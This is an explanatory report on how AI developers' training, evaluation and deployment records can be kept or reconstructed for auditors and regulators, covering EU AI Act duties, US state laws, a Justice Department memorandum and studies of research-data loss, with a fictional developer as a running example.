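# Reconstructing AI development records after the fact for external review

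## What would an outside reviewer ask an AI developer to show?

A development record is any stored information about how a company built, tested or deployed an AI model, whether or not anyone made it as documentation. Signed approvals and unread error logs both count. External reviewers (auditors, regulators, courts, prosecutors, independent evaluators) depend on these records because they arrive after the work is over, and the finished model doesn't include a history of how it was made. When the records are incomplete, the developer has to attempt a reconstruction, which is an account of a past event that someone produces from the surviving evidence after a reviewer asks for it.

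Reviewers have so far seen little of this material. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether a company withheld bad results. They propose audits with deep access to non-public material, and their list of what an auditor might ask for ranges from the model itself to approval emails and casual conversations with staff. How much of that list a developer can supply depends on which items its normal work produces and which someone has to write separately.

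### How developers make and release a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes development as a series of stages that overlap in practice and are sometimes carried out by different companies. Several companies may therefore hold records for the same model.

Developers and data workers begin by gathering text and other material from across the internet, cleaning it and converting it to a uniform format. They then use filters to remove duplicates and harmful content and to adjust the balance of topics and sources. Software produces many records of this work, including download logs with addresses and times, and a code history that shows who changed which filter on what day. No program automatically records the team's reasons, such as why it chose one collection over another or how it interpreted a licence. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine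 Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, point out that common tracking tools capture dataset versions and training settings but were not designed to record preprocessing steps or selection choices.

In pre-training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next fragment of text. After each batch, the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. A training run is one execution of this process with fixed code, settings and data. Large runs last weeks or months, and machines fail, so engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights they can restart from. Checkpoints, settings files and job logs therefore accumulate even if no one is thinking about reviewers. But a record of who authorised the run, or why the team skipped some data halfway through, exists only if someone wrote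 it down.

Post-training turns a pre-trained model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant, into a useful one. Staff first train it further on example conversations, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from automatic checks, from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from a mixture whose proportions engineers set by hand. A small change to that mixture can alter how the finished model treats its users. The code history will show the old and new numbers, the date of the change, and the engineer's account that made it, but not who had the authority to decide or what else the team considered. Some of that may survive in chat messages, for as long as the chat program keeps them.

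Developers evaluate the model next, and again after every significant change. An evaluation harness, the software that gives a model test questions and scores its answers, typically saves the questions, answers and scores as it runs. Staff have to add why they chose those tests, how many attempts came before the published one, and what weaknesses they knew of when they signed off.

At deployment the model becomes part of a larger system. The answers users get depend on the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message), settings that control how varied the answers are, and safety filters. Release software logs most changes to these, and servers log requests, but a person has to write down the decision to launch, with its conditions and exceptions.

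The company then keeps editing the system prompt, patching filters, or swapping in new weights under the same product name, sometimes in a hurry. Old records meanwhile get deleted as a matter of routine. Full records of a project can run to terabytes, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails*, and storage costs money. Records can be lost this way without bad faith. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a made-up sample audit finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule purged key data before an incident investigation began.

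At all six stages, machines leave some of the record and people must write the rest. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a logging system that separates the two, collecting technical events from software and approvals, waivers and reasons from people. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 21 empirical studies. They conclude that nobody can deduce information about process from a system's components, and that this information may be very hard to recover if the team doesn't write it down during development.

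Chat messages fall on both sides of this division because software keeps them automatically, but their content is a person's statement. In *State v. Lester*, a North Carolina case in the UNC School of Government (2026) guide for judges, the court held that data a machine produces with no human input is not hearsay, while human statements that a computer merely stores must pass the usual hearsay rules. A job log and a chat message on the same server can therefore need different treatment.

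### Four kinds of evidence

A reviewer's requests, long as the lists are, come down to data provenance, training decisions, evaluation results and deployment changes.

Provenance is the documented history of where a dataset or model came from and what people did to it. For data, Vonderhaar and colleagues propose recording the source, the method and date of collection, the criteria for inclusion, and every cleaning or labelling step, with a name and date for each step. Gomez and colleagues suggest testing such records by having an auditor trace a worrying output back through the pipeline to the source content, which would require more than a list of sources.

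Evidence about training decisions has to show what the team did and who authorized it. Brundage and colleagues list training procedures and design decisions alongside request tickets, escalation threads, decision logs and board minutes. An auditor can run checks that Gomez and colleagues propose, such as searching the code history for changes that no document explains and the minutes for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern.

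To judge a published evaluation score, a reviewer needs the test questions, the exact wording the harness used to present them, the scoring rules and the model's raw answers. For red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke harmful behaviour, the reviewer needs the unedited log of attacks and responses.

Records of deployment changes show which system a given user was talking to. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When a complaint arrives months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was serving that channel, with which instructions and settings, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They write that organisations often cannot do this because the information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. This is plausible, but they support it with constructed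 scenarios and don't count how often it happens.

These bodies of evidence are much more useful together than apart. A regulator can learn little about a harmful answer from a safety score unless someone can connect the tested model to the one that gave the answer. One way is to compare hashes of the model weights. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so matching hashes show that the company tested and released the same weights. They don't show whether the system prompt and filters were also the same.

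### What makes a record good enough to rely on

Records managers developed criteria for this long before AI developers needed them. The International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 15489-1 (2016) lists four qualities of a record that can serve as authoritative evidence: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. A record can have some of these qualities without the others.

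An authentic record is what it appears to be, and was created by the person and on the date it states. If a manager signs a launch approval in September and dates it March, the form is not authentic, even if it is complete, legible and accurate about the decision.

A record is reliable if its content is a full and accurate account of the facts. According to ISO, records should come from people with direct knowledge, or from systems in routine use, at the time of the event or soon afterwards. If a press officer writes in good faith that a model learned only from public web pages, unaware that an engineer had added a collection of scanned books, the document is authentic but unreliable.

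Integrity means that the record is complete and unaltered, with any authorised addition marked and traceable. An engineer who tidies an evaluation log by deleting the runs that scored badly destroys its integrity. Developers can chain log entries together by hash so that later tampering is detectable, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an action nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. An auditor who finds the chain intact therefore knows that nobody altered the entries, but not whether they cover everything.

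A usable record is one that people can find, retrieve and interpret within a reasonable time. The Digital Preservation Coalition, which advises archives on digital material, treats a record as content together with its context and structure. If a results file contains the line "run 417b: 0.83" and nobody at the company remembers which model 417b was or what the number measures, only the content has survived. AI work is especially prone to this problem because a checkpoint or a score means little without the accompanying code and settings.

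A reconstruction cannot meet the timing condition in ISO's account of reliability because it is made after the fact. It can still be authentic if the developer gives its true author and date, and it can draw on older material that does meet the condition.

### Five sources of a later account

A contemporaneous record is one that a person or system involved in an event makes at the time. Minutes that give the reasons for a decision are the best example, because they preserve the decision and its context together.

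A by-product trace also dates from the event, but it comes from work done for another purpose. Examples include a checkpoint an engineer saved in case of a crash, a cloud provider's invoice, and a message asking a colleague to look at a chart. Such a trace is more credible because nobody shaped it with a reviewer in mind. NHSCFA's *Business rules record management*, the record-keeping rules of an English anti-fraud authority, lists being a by-product of the activity as one mark of an adequate record. However, a trace needs interpreting. An invoice may show that a thousand chips ran for nine days without showing what they were doing.

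Re-running the process means repeating a training step or a test and comparing the outcome with the original. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking fine-tuning that a client has outsourced, illustrates what this requires. Readers can use its stored evidence to inspect the recorded decisions and recalculate the reported summaries. To execute the audits again, they also need large arrays of numbers that the stored evidence omits, the same revisions of model and data, and compatible chips and software. Even then, a similar result shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the original, since another procedure might also have produced it.

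A reviewer who has the finished model and some idea of what to look for can infer some things about how it was developed without historical records. Membership inference, for instance, statistically tests whether a given text was in the training data. Such methods give probabilities about what went into a model, but almost no information about who approved what.

The remaining source is people's memory, which may be the only one for a reason that nobody wrote down. But memory fades, and the people who know most about a decision often have a stake in how it looks. American evidence law reflects a similar caution. Under Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a note can be used in place of a witness's lost memory only if the witness made or adopted it while the matter was fresh in their mind.

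This reference ranks the five sources by how much of a past event each can usually establish on its own. The ranking doesn't come from any standard or statute, and there will be exceptions. For example, a hash match between two weight files is better evidence that they are identical than a signed memo saying so.

### An invented case

Take a fictional developer, Tamarisk, which released a chat model in June 2025. In December 2026, eighteen months later, a regulator writes to the company about a user who received dangerous advice on medication. The letter asks for four things:

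- what data the model saw in training, and in particular whether it included posts from a certain patients' forum;
- who approved a change to the reward in April 2025, which gave more weight to users' ratings of answers, and why;
- how Tamarisk obtained the figure in its launch document, according to which the model refused 94% of harmful requests;
- which version of the model, with which system prompt and filters, answered users on 14 August 2025.

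Tamarisk still has the released weights, a few checkpoints, its code history and the launch document. It has release tickets for most changes, but staff could also edit the system prompt directly through a web page. The evaluation team has updated its harness several times since the launch. The company's chat program deletes messages after twelve months, and two of the three engineers who worked on the reward have left. Nobody has checked whether the original data files are still in storage.

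## Who can demand development records, and what must developers keep?

In its letter to Tamarisk, the regulator assumes that the company should have the answers. Whether the law requires that depends on where Tamarisk sells its model, what customers use it for and when the model came out. Laws also differ in whether they require a developer to write a record, keep it, give it to an authority or publish it. American state laws mostly concern publishing, while the European Union has requirements of all four kinds. Parties to a lawsuit can get records through a court even if no AI law required the developer to make them, but a court can't make a company hand over records it no longer has.

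### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) distinguishes AI models from AI systems, the products companies build around models. Its most detailed record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. Others are safety components in products that already need outside approval under EU product law, such as medical devices.

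Article 11 requires the provider, meaning the company that markets the system under its own name, to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe where its training data came from, how staff selected, labelled and cleaned it, what they designed the system to optimise, and their main design choices, with the rationale and assumptions. The documentation must also include test procedures, metrics, test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, and a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

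That covers much of what a reviewer would want, but Article 11 sets a deadline only for the finished file, not for writing each part. A team could write up its reasons for a two-year-old design choice in the month before launch, from memory and old tickets, and still comply. The file's account of that choice would already be a reconstruction. The test reports come closest to contemporaneous records because they are signed and dated.

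Article 12, titled "Record-keeping", concerns systems in operation. It requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the product after release. These logs show what the finished system did, so an investigator would learn almost nothing from them about how the company trained it.

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, its quality management documents and any decisions by outside assessors until ten years after the system goes on the market. Each member state decides how these documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

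None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them six days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators gave late technical standards as one reason. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

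The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 12, 18 and 19, but it eased Article 11 for smaller firms. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and slightly larger companies, may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission has yet to design. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can also limit the documentation, logging and retention duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

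A high-risk system put on the market before the new dates is exempt from the Act unless the provider later changes its design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Under the recitals to the European Union's Omnibus, the exemption depends on when the first unit was released, and it also covers later units of the same type as long as the design stays the same. To rely on it, a company may have to prove when it released the first unit and that it has changed nothing significant since. It would need a dated description of the original design, which the exemption does not require it to write.

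In one case, the law requires developers to delete data but keep an explanation of why they used it. Providers may exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and their processing records must state why no other data would do. A later outside reviewer can therefore read the justification but can't repeat the analysis.

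### General-purpose models

Tamarisk's chat model probably isn't a high-risk system, but it would be a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Rules for these have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't postpone them. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), the Commission's working test is whether training took more than 10²³ arithmetical operations and whether the model can produce outputs such as text, images or video.

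Article 53 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover at least the model's architecture and release date, the training methods, the key design choices and their rationale, the type and provenance of the data, and how the provider obtained, selected and filtered that data. For models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, the documentation must also describe evaluation strategies and results, red-teaming, and adaptations such as fine-tuning.

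Article 53 sets no retention period, unlike Article 18, which requires documentation to be kept for ten years. It also exempts providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, from keeping the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. Anyone can download and test such a model, but there may be no record of why its developer filtered out a dataset.

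The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, partly makes up for the missing retention period. Signatories commit to filling in a standard documentation form, updating it as the model changes, and keeping earlier versions until ten years after the model reaches the market. They also commit to protecting the information from unintended alteration, which is close to what records managers mean by integrity. But the Code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways.

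In the Code's safety chapter, signatories with systemic-risk models promise to keep documentation of the model's architecture, its integration into products, its evaluations and its safety measures, again for ten years. They also agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, but they don't have to compile these records in one place until the AI Office asks. This spares companies from maintaining a separate file, but their ability to answer a request then depends on whether the scattered originals still exist. If a chat program has deleted the discussion in which managers accepted a risk, the company will have to compile its account from whatever is left.

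### Requests, inspections and orders to stop deleting

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office separate powers over certain AI systems. These include systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as Tamarisk did, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The powers have exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some uses in finance, policing and the courts.

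For these systems, the European Union allows two types of information request. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the answer must be correct and not misleading. A request by formal decision obliges the company to reply, and the company can be fined for an incomplete or false answer. Inspectors can enter premises in the EU, copy data and records, and seal offices during the inspection. They can also ask staff for explanations and record the answers, which gives them access to information that was never written down if the people who remember it still work there.

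The AI Office has five years to act on an infringement, counted from the day the infringement ends if it continued over time. A provider may delete its automatic logs after six months. An investigation into a one-off infringement could therefore lawfully begin four and a half years after the provider deleted the logs that would have settled the matter.

An authority can close this gap by ordering a company to stop deleting records. Article 75a(6)(b), also new in the Omnibus, lets the AI Office require an operator to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. The wording resembles that of a power the Commission already had over large platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, and had used in a well-known case.

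On 8 January 2026 Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, announced that the Commission had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year. Grok is the chatbot built into X, and users had been using it to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. It came before the Commission's formal investigation into Grok, which opened on 26 January.

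A retention order covers material that no statute lists, including drafts, chat messages and half-finished tests, but it must be issued before the material is deleted. Tamarisk's chat program deletes messages after twelve months, so an order in March 2026 would have saved the discussion of the April 2025 reward change, while an order in December 2026 would come about eight months too late. Article 75a covers systems, and the Act's articles on general-purpose models contain no equivalent power. A developer that only licenses its model to other companies would therefore face requests for information but no retention order under Article 75a.

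### Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025

Article 53 also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of this summary. It was published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The template covers all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning.

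Some of the template is easy to complete from memory. The provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under a billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), from a billion to ten trillion, or more. Other parts require surviving logs. The provider must name each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up over 3% of all the public data it used in that medium, measured after filtering. It must also list the top 10% of internet domains from its own web crawling, ranked by amount of content scraped. Smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A company that kept its filtered text but discarded the web addresses would have trouble compiling this list.

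Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to publish a summary and meet the Act's other duties for these models. Paragraph 33 of the notice also allows gaps in these summaries if a provider cannot give parts of the information "despite their best efforts", because it "is not available" or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider should "clearly state and justify" the gaps. A footnote directs providers to the template's comment boxes, which are labelled optional.

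The allowance is reasonable for the oldest models. Nobody training a model in 2022 could have known that a regulator would one day want a list of the top tenth of domains by size, and a company can't publish information that no longer exists. Without an exception, providers would have to withdraw those models from Europe or make up the missing figures. When a provider admits a gap, readers also learn which part of the history is missing and can ask why.

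The case is weaker for models released shortly before the cut-off. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and providers could read in its recitals that they would have to list their main data collections. The AI Office consulted on the template that summer. A company that released a model in June 2025, as Tamarisk did, had ten months' notice of the duty, though not of its details.

This wording also lets a provider state that information is unavailable whether it lost its crawl logs in a 2023 disk failure, never kept any, or deleted them last spring. The test of disproportionate burden is worse in this respect, because the burden of finding information is greater when the archive is disorganized. Meanwhile, a provider with good records has to publish a full list, which copyright holders can use to sue it. If two companies scraped the same sites, the one that kept worse records may therefore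 have to disclose less and face less legal risk.

How much this allowance rewards poor record-keeping depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "best efforts". The Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, demand corrections, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could also ask when the records disappeared and who looked for them. I think a company that deleted its logs after July 2025 would struggle to show best efforts on any ordinary reading of the term. But the European Commission didn't tell providers to preserve their remaining records in the meantime, and routine deletion could empty most archives in two years. A short instruction to stop deleting training-data records would have limited the allowance to providers who need it.

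New models can't use the exception, so it gives no one a reason to keep poor records from now on, but it may still affect new models indirectly. When a provider bases a new version on a model already on the market and the two need different summaries, the new summary only has to cover the additional training data and link to the original model's summary. Any gap in the original summary therefore carries over to later versions. Mishcon de Reya note that a company becomes the provider of a new model, and loses the extra time, if it modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original training computation. Even then, it only has to report the data it added.

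The summary wouldn't settle the question about the patients' forum in any case, because Tamarisk would have to name the forum only if it were among the largest tenth of the domains it scraped. For smaller sites, the Commission recommends but doesn't require that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used a domain's content. The AI Office doesn't check individual works.

### California, New York and Illinois

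California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Every few months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

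The statute has few record-keeping requirements. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. That clause covers only information removed from a publication, not test results that never went into a draft. Developers have no general duty to keep training data, evaluation logs or minutes of the launch decision.

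Once a company has posted its framework and outsiders have archived the page, it can't quietly revise what it promised on that date. The summaries it sends to the state are also dated copies outside its control. A later investigator can compare these statements with the company's internal files, which is useful even if the statements are brief and the company wrote them for outside readers.

New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required large developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to replace much of its text with language modelled on SB 53, which contains no such duty. The amended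 Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, says the Act's main requirements are to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the law takes effect. An audit requirement can improve record-keeping even if it doesn't mention retention, because a company that expects an auditor every year has a practical reason to keep what the auditor will ask for. The effect depends on what auditors accept as evidence. A company needs few records if they accept a manager's description of how it followed its framework, but more if they ask to see documents such as the approval for a particular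 launch.

### The US Justice Department's memorandum

US federal prosecutors now have instructions to look at AI records, although no federal statute lists what a company must keep. On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how prosecutors should judge corporate compliance programmes, which are companies' internal arrangements for preventing and detecting crime. The memorandum covers companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026). The department now calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026.

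According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), prosecutors are to ask whether a company's files "permit a reliable account" of what people did around its use of AI (the instructions they gave, the decisions they made and the warnings they raised) and of what the system itself did. Example questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

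Blanche's test works quite differently from the EU's annexes, which a provider satisfies by producing a document with the right headings. A company could do well under the test without such a document if its tickets, server logs and emails together show who told the system to do what, and could do badly with a polished compliance file that doesn't explain one night's transactions. The test is also unusual in mentioning warnings. Neither Annex IV nor Annex XI requires a record of the objections that staff raised before a decision, which is often what an investigator most wants to know.

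Blanche also told prosecutors to look at zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI supplier doesn't store customers' prompts or the model's outputs after processing them. Customers often choose this for privacy or confidentiality. Prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the customer kept other evidence. A law firm that uses such a service to summarise public judgments has little to explain. A company whose AI agent signs contracts overnight would need to explain its choice more fully, and might answer that its own servers stored every instruction and action. If neither the supplier nor the customer kept the prompts, nobody can re-run the episode with the same inputs.

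The memorandum states that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). But prosecutors weigh the quality of a compliance programme when they decide whether to charge a company, so poor records may make leniency less likely. According to Blanche, weak controls don't by themselves prove criminal intent under most statutes, and prosecutors may credit a sound programme even if it failed to stop an offence.

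It's unclear how far back the test reaches for a developer. The phrase about human decisions "around" the use of AI fits a bank that deploys an agent better than a laboratory that adjusted a reward twenty months earlier. If the adjustment were part of a suspected fraud, prosecutors would surely ask about it. In an ordinary product-safety inquiry like the one into Tamarisk, the memorandum may have no bearing.

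### Which evidence the rules cover

The table compares the main regimes across the four kinds of evidence. New York's and Illinois's laws are broadly similar to California's, but Illinois adds audits.

| Regime | Data provenance | Training decisions | Evaluation results | Deployment changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Sources, selection, labelling and cleaning | Main design choices, with reasons | Signed test reports and test logs | Description of changes; operating logs for at least six months |
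| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Description on request; public summary | Key design choices, with reasons | Results; more detail for systemic-risk models | Model version names and release dates |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | A report for each new or substantially modified model |
| Justice Department memorandum (no duty) | Not specified | Human decisions and warnings around the use of AI | Not specified | What people told the system and what it did |
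| EU retention orders | Existing records within the order's scope | The same | The same | The same |

European rules cover data provenance most fully, while the American state laws barely cover it. Most regimes cover evaluation results, usually as summaries. The developer decides what goes into a summary, and no duty now in force expressly requires it to keep the test questions, the evaluation harness and the model's raw answers so that someone could check the score. The EU's rule on signed test logs, which will apply to high-risk systems from the end of 2027, will come closest to requiring this.

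EU law requires developers to document the reasons for their design choices in training, but not who approved those choices, which options they rejected or when they decided. Signatories to the Code of Practice also track key decisions about risk for systemic-risk models, though they may assemble that account afterwards. A change to the reward partway through post-training could fall outside both the law and the Code if nobody thought of it as a risk decision.

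These laws are weakest on changes to a deployed chatbot. A provider has to identify model versions and say when they reached the market, but none of the laws expressly requires a record if Tamarisk's staff rewrite the system prompt or loosen a filter through a web page. The regulator may ask what instructions the model had on 14 August 2025. If Tamarisk couldn't answer, it would have broken none of the record-keeping rules described here, unless someone had ordered it to keep that information or its product counted as high-risk after the new dates.

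## How often do attempts to rebuild missing research records succeed?

If no law required Tamarisk to keep a record, its answer to the regulator depends on what it can still recover. Nobody seems to have counted how often AI developers recover missing records. The closest thing to a measured success rate comes from scientists' attempts to recover other scientists' work. Their results depend heavily on whether the task is to find the original files, run old code again, or rebuild the work from a written description, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

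### Finding the original files

In April 2013, Vines, Albert and colleagues emailed researchers to ask for the data behind 516 biology papers published from 1991 to 2011 (*The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age*, 2013). All the papers used body measurements of plants or animals, so that differences between fields wouldn't distort the comparison. The team received 101 datasets, about one in five. For another 20 papers, the researchers still had the data but wouldn't share it, and for 37 they had lost it or had it on hardware they could no longer read. The team couldn't determine the status of the data for the other 358 papers, because no email address worked, nobody replied, or the reply didn't make it clear.

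The study's best-known figure is that the odds of the data still existing fell by 17% with each year of a paper's age, but this covers only the 158 papers whose authors gave a clear answer. Odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of loss, so the probability falls more slowly than that at first. For example, a dataset with a 90% chance of surviving today has odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.83 for each further year gives odds of about 3.5 to 1 after five years, a probability of 78%, and 1.4 to 1 after ten years, or 58%. Given the statistical uncertainty, the yearly decline could plausibly be anything from 10% to 21%, which puts the ten-year probability between 76% and 46%.

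Some of the "lost" data was only inconvenient to retrieve. Authors thought it might be in a parent's attic or on a floppy disk they had no drive for, and they were unwilling to spend days on a stranger's request. A regulator who can compel an answer would recover some of these files. But authors who had lost their data may have been less inclined to reply, in which case the true losses were higher.

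At this rate Tamarisk's eighteen months would hardly matter, since a 90% chance that the files survive would fall only to about 87%. But Vines and colleagues studied individual academics, who lose files in different ways than companies do. A company usually has shared storage and backups, so a stolen laptop rarely holds the only copy of a file, and the company keeps its code history when an engineer leaves. It also has a financial reason to keep training data. Companies do delete files on purpose, though, and their lawyers may prefer short retention periods. A company that closes can lose all its files within a week.

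Scheduled deletion also changes the shape of the curve, from a gradual decline to a sudden drop. All of Tamarisk's chat messages exist after eleven months and none after thirteen, and an average yearly rate describes neither situation. For a reviewer who wants to know what is left, the deletion schedule is a better guide than the age of the project.

### Running old code again

Files that survive may no longer work. The largest studies of this problem looked at Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code, explanatory text and the output from the last time someone ran the code. Because the old output is saved in the file, a program can re-run thousands of notebooks and check whether the new output matches the old.

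Pimentel, Murta and colleagues tested the reproducibility of public notebooks on GitHub in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*. Samuel and Mietchen (2023) tested notebooks that accompanied published papers and listed the software they needed, in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*.

| | Public notebooks on GitHub | Notebooks from biomedical papers |
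|---|---|---|
| Tried | 863,878 | 15,817 |
| Ran without error | 208,323 (24.1%) | 1,203 (7.6%) |
| Gave the same results | 34,836 (4.0%) | 879 (5.6%) |

Most failures came from problems with software packages. Notebooks rely on packages that other people write and update, and the code stops if one is missing or has changed too much. In the biomedical study, the packages wouldn't install for 34% of the notebooks, and another 42% stopped because a package was still missing. About 8% couldn't find a data file, often because the code gave a location that existed only on the author's computer. The papers also linked to 122 repositories that no longer existed at that address, including 49 that Samuel and Mietchen had found missing two years earlier.

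Developers' own lists of required software helped less than one would expect. When a GitHub notebook came without a list, Pimentel and colleagues installed a large standard bundle of scientific packages. These notebooks failed because of a missing package less often (31%) than notebooks that came with a list (45%). A developer's dependency file is a development record, and these figures suggest that many such files were incomplete from the start.

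A bigger problem for a reviewer than a missing package is that notebooks also let users run pieces of code in any order, change or delete them afterwards, and save the file with the old output still in place. Pimentel and colleagues found gaps in the numbering of the steps in 77% of the notebooks whose order they could determine. A gap means that someone ran or reran code in a way the saved file doesn't show. Sometimes this is harmless, but in other cases the file contains an answer that its code can't produce, and nobody who has only the file can tell what did produce it.

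These percentages are close to a minimum, because both teams used automatic programs that stopped at the first error, and the GitHub study also stopped any notebook after five minutes. A patient engineer would do better. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) examined 42,546 popular notebooks, of which 34,659 failed to run, and classed only 21.3% as beyond repair. But some of the repairs used a language model to invent input data in place of a missing file, which helps test whether the code works but can't show what it originally calculated.

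Recent AI research adds obstacles that a package list can't remove. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) re-ran the software behind 18 papers on finding security flaws with AI. Ten worked as published, one worked after a small repair, and seven still failed after repair attempts. Installing missing packages was quick, taking a median of 42 seconds, but four of the failures involved outside services or datasets that the researchers couldn't supply. As *ReproRepo* (2026) points out, modern research code often needs specialised chips, large datasets and calls to a commercial language model, and nobody outside the supplier can reinstall a withdrawn model.

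### Rebuilding the work from a description

If the code is gone, someone can try to rewrite it from a paper or memo. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff describes trying to re-implement 255 machine learning papers between 2012 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. By that standard, 162 papers (63.5%) were reproduced, one of them after four and a half years of intermittent work.

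The age of a paper made no detectable difference, although the oldest dated from 1984. Age did matter for the biologists' data, but the contrast makes sense because a published description stays as complete as it was when it was written. The failures Raff recalled came from problems such as a missing step, an ambiguous symbol, or a setting that seemed too minor to mention but mattered a great deal.

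Often only the authors could fill these gaps. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers. The attempt succeeded in 22 of the 26 cases where they replied and in one of the 24 where they didn't. The missing details may not explain all of this large difference, since, as Raff acknowledges, a reply may also have encouraged another try. Two of the three engineers who worked on Tamarisk's reward have left, so the company should probably talk to the third before doing anything else.

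The 63.5% success rate comes from one person's attempts to reproduce papers that interested him, so it may not hold for other researchers or other papers. It is least informative about the cases that matter most here. Every large language model needs a computing cluster, and Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed one, even though he had access to clusters.

### How well AI agents do it now

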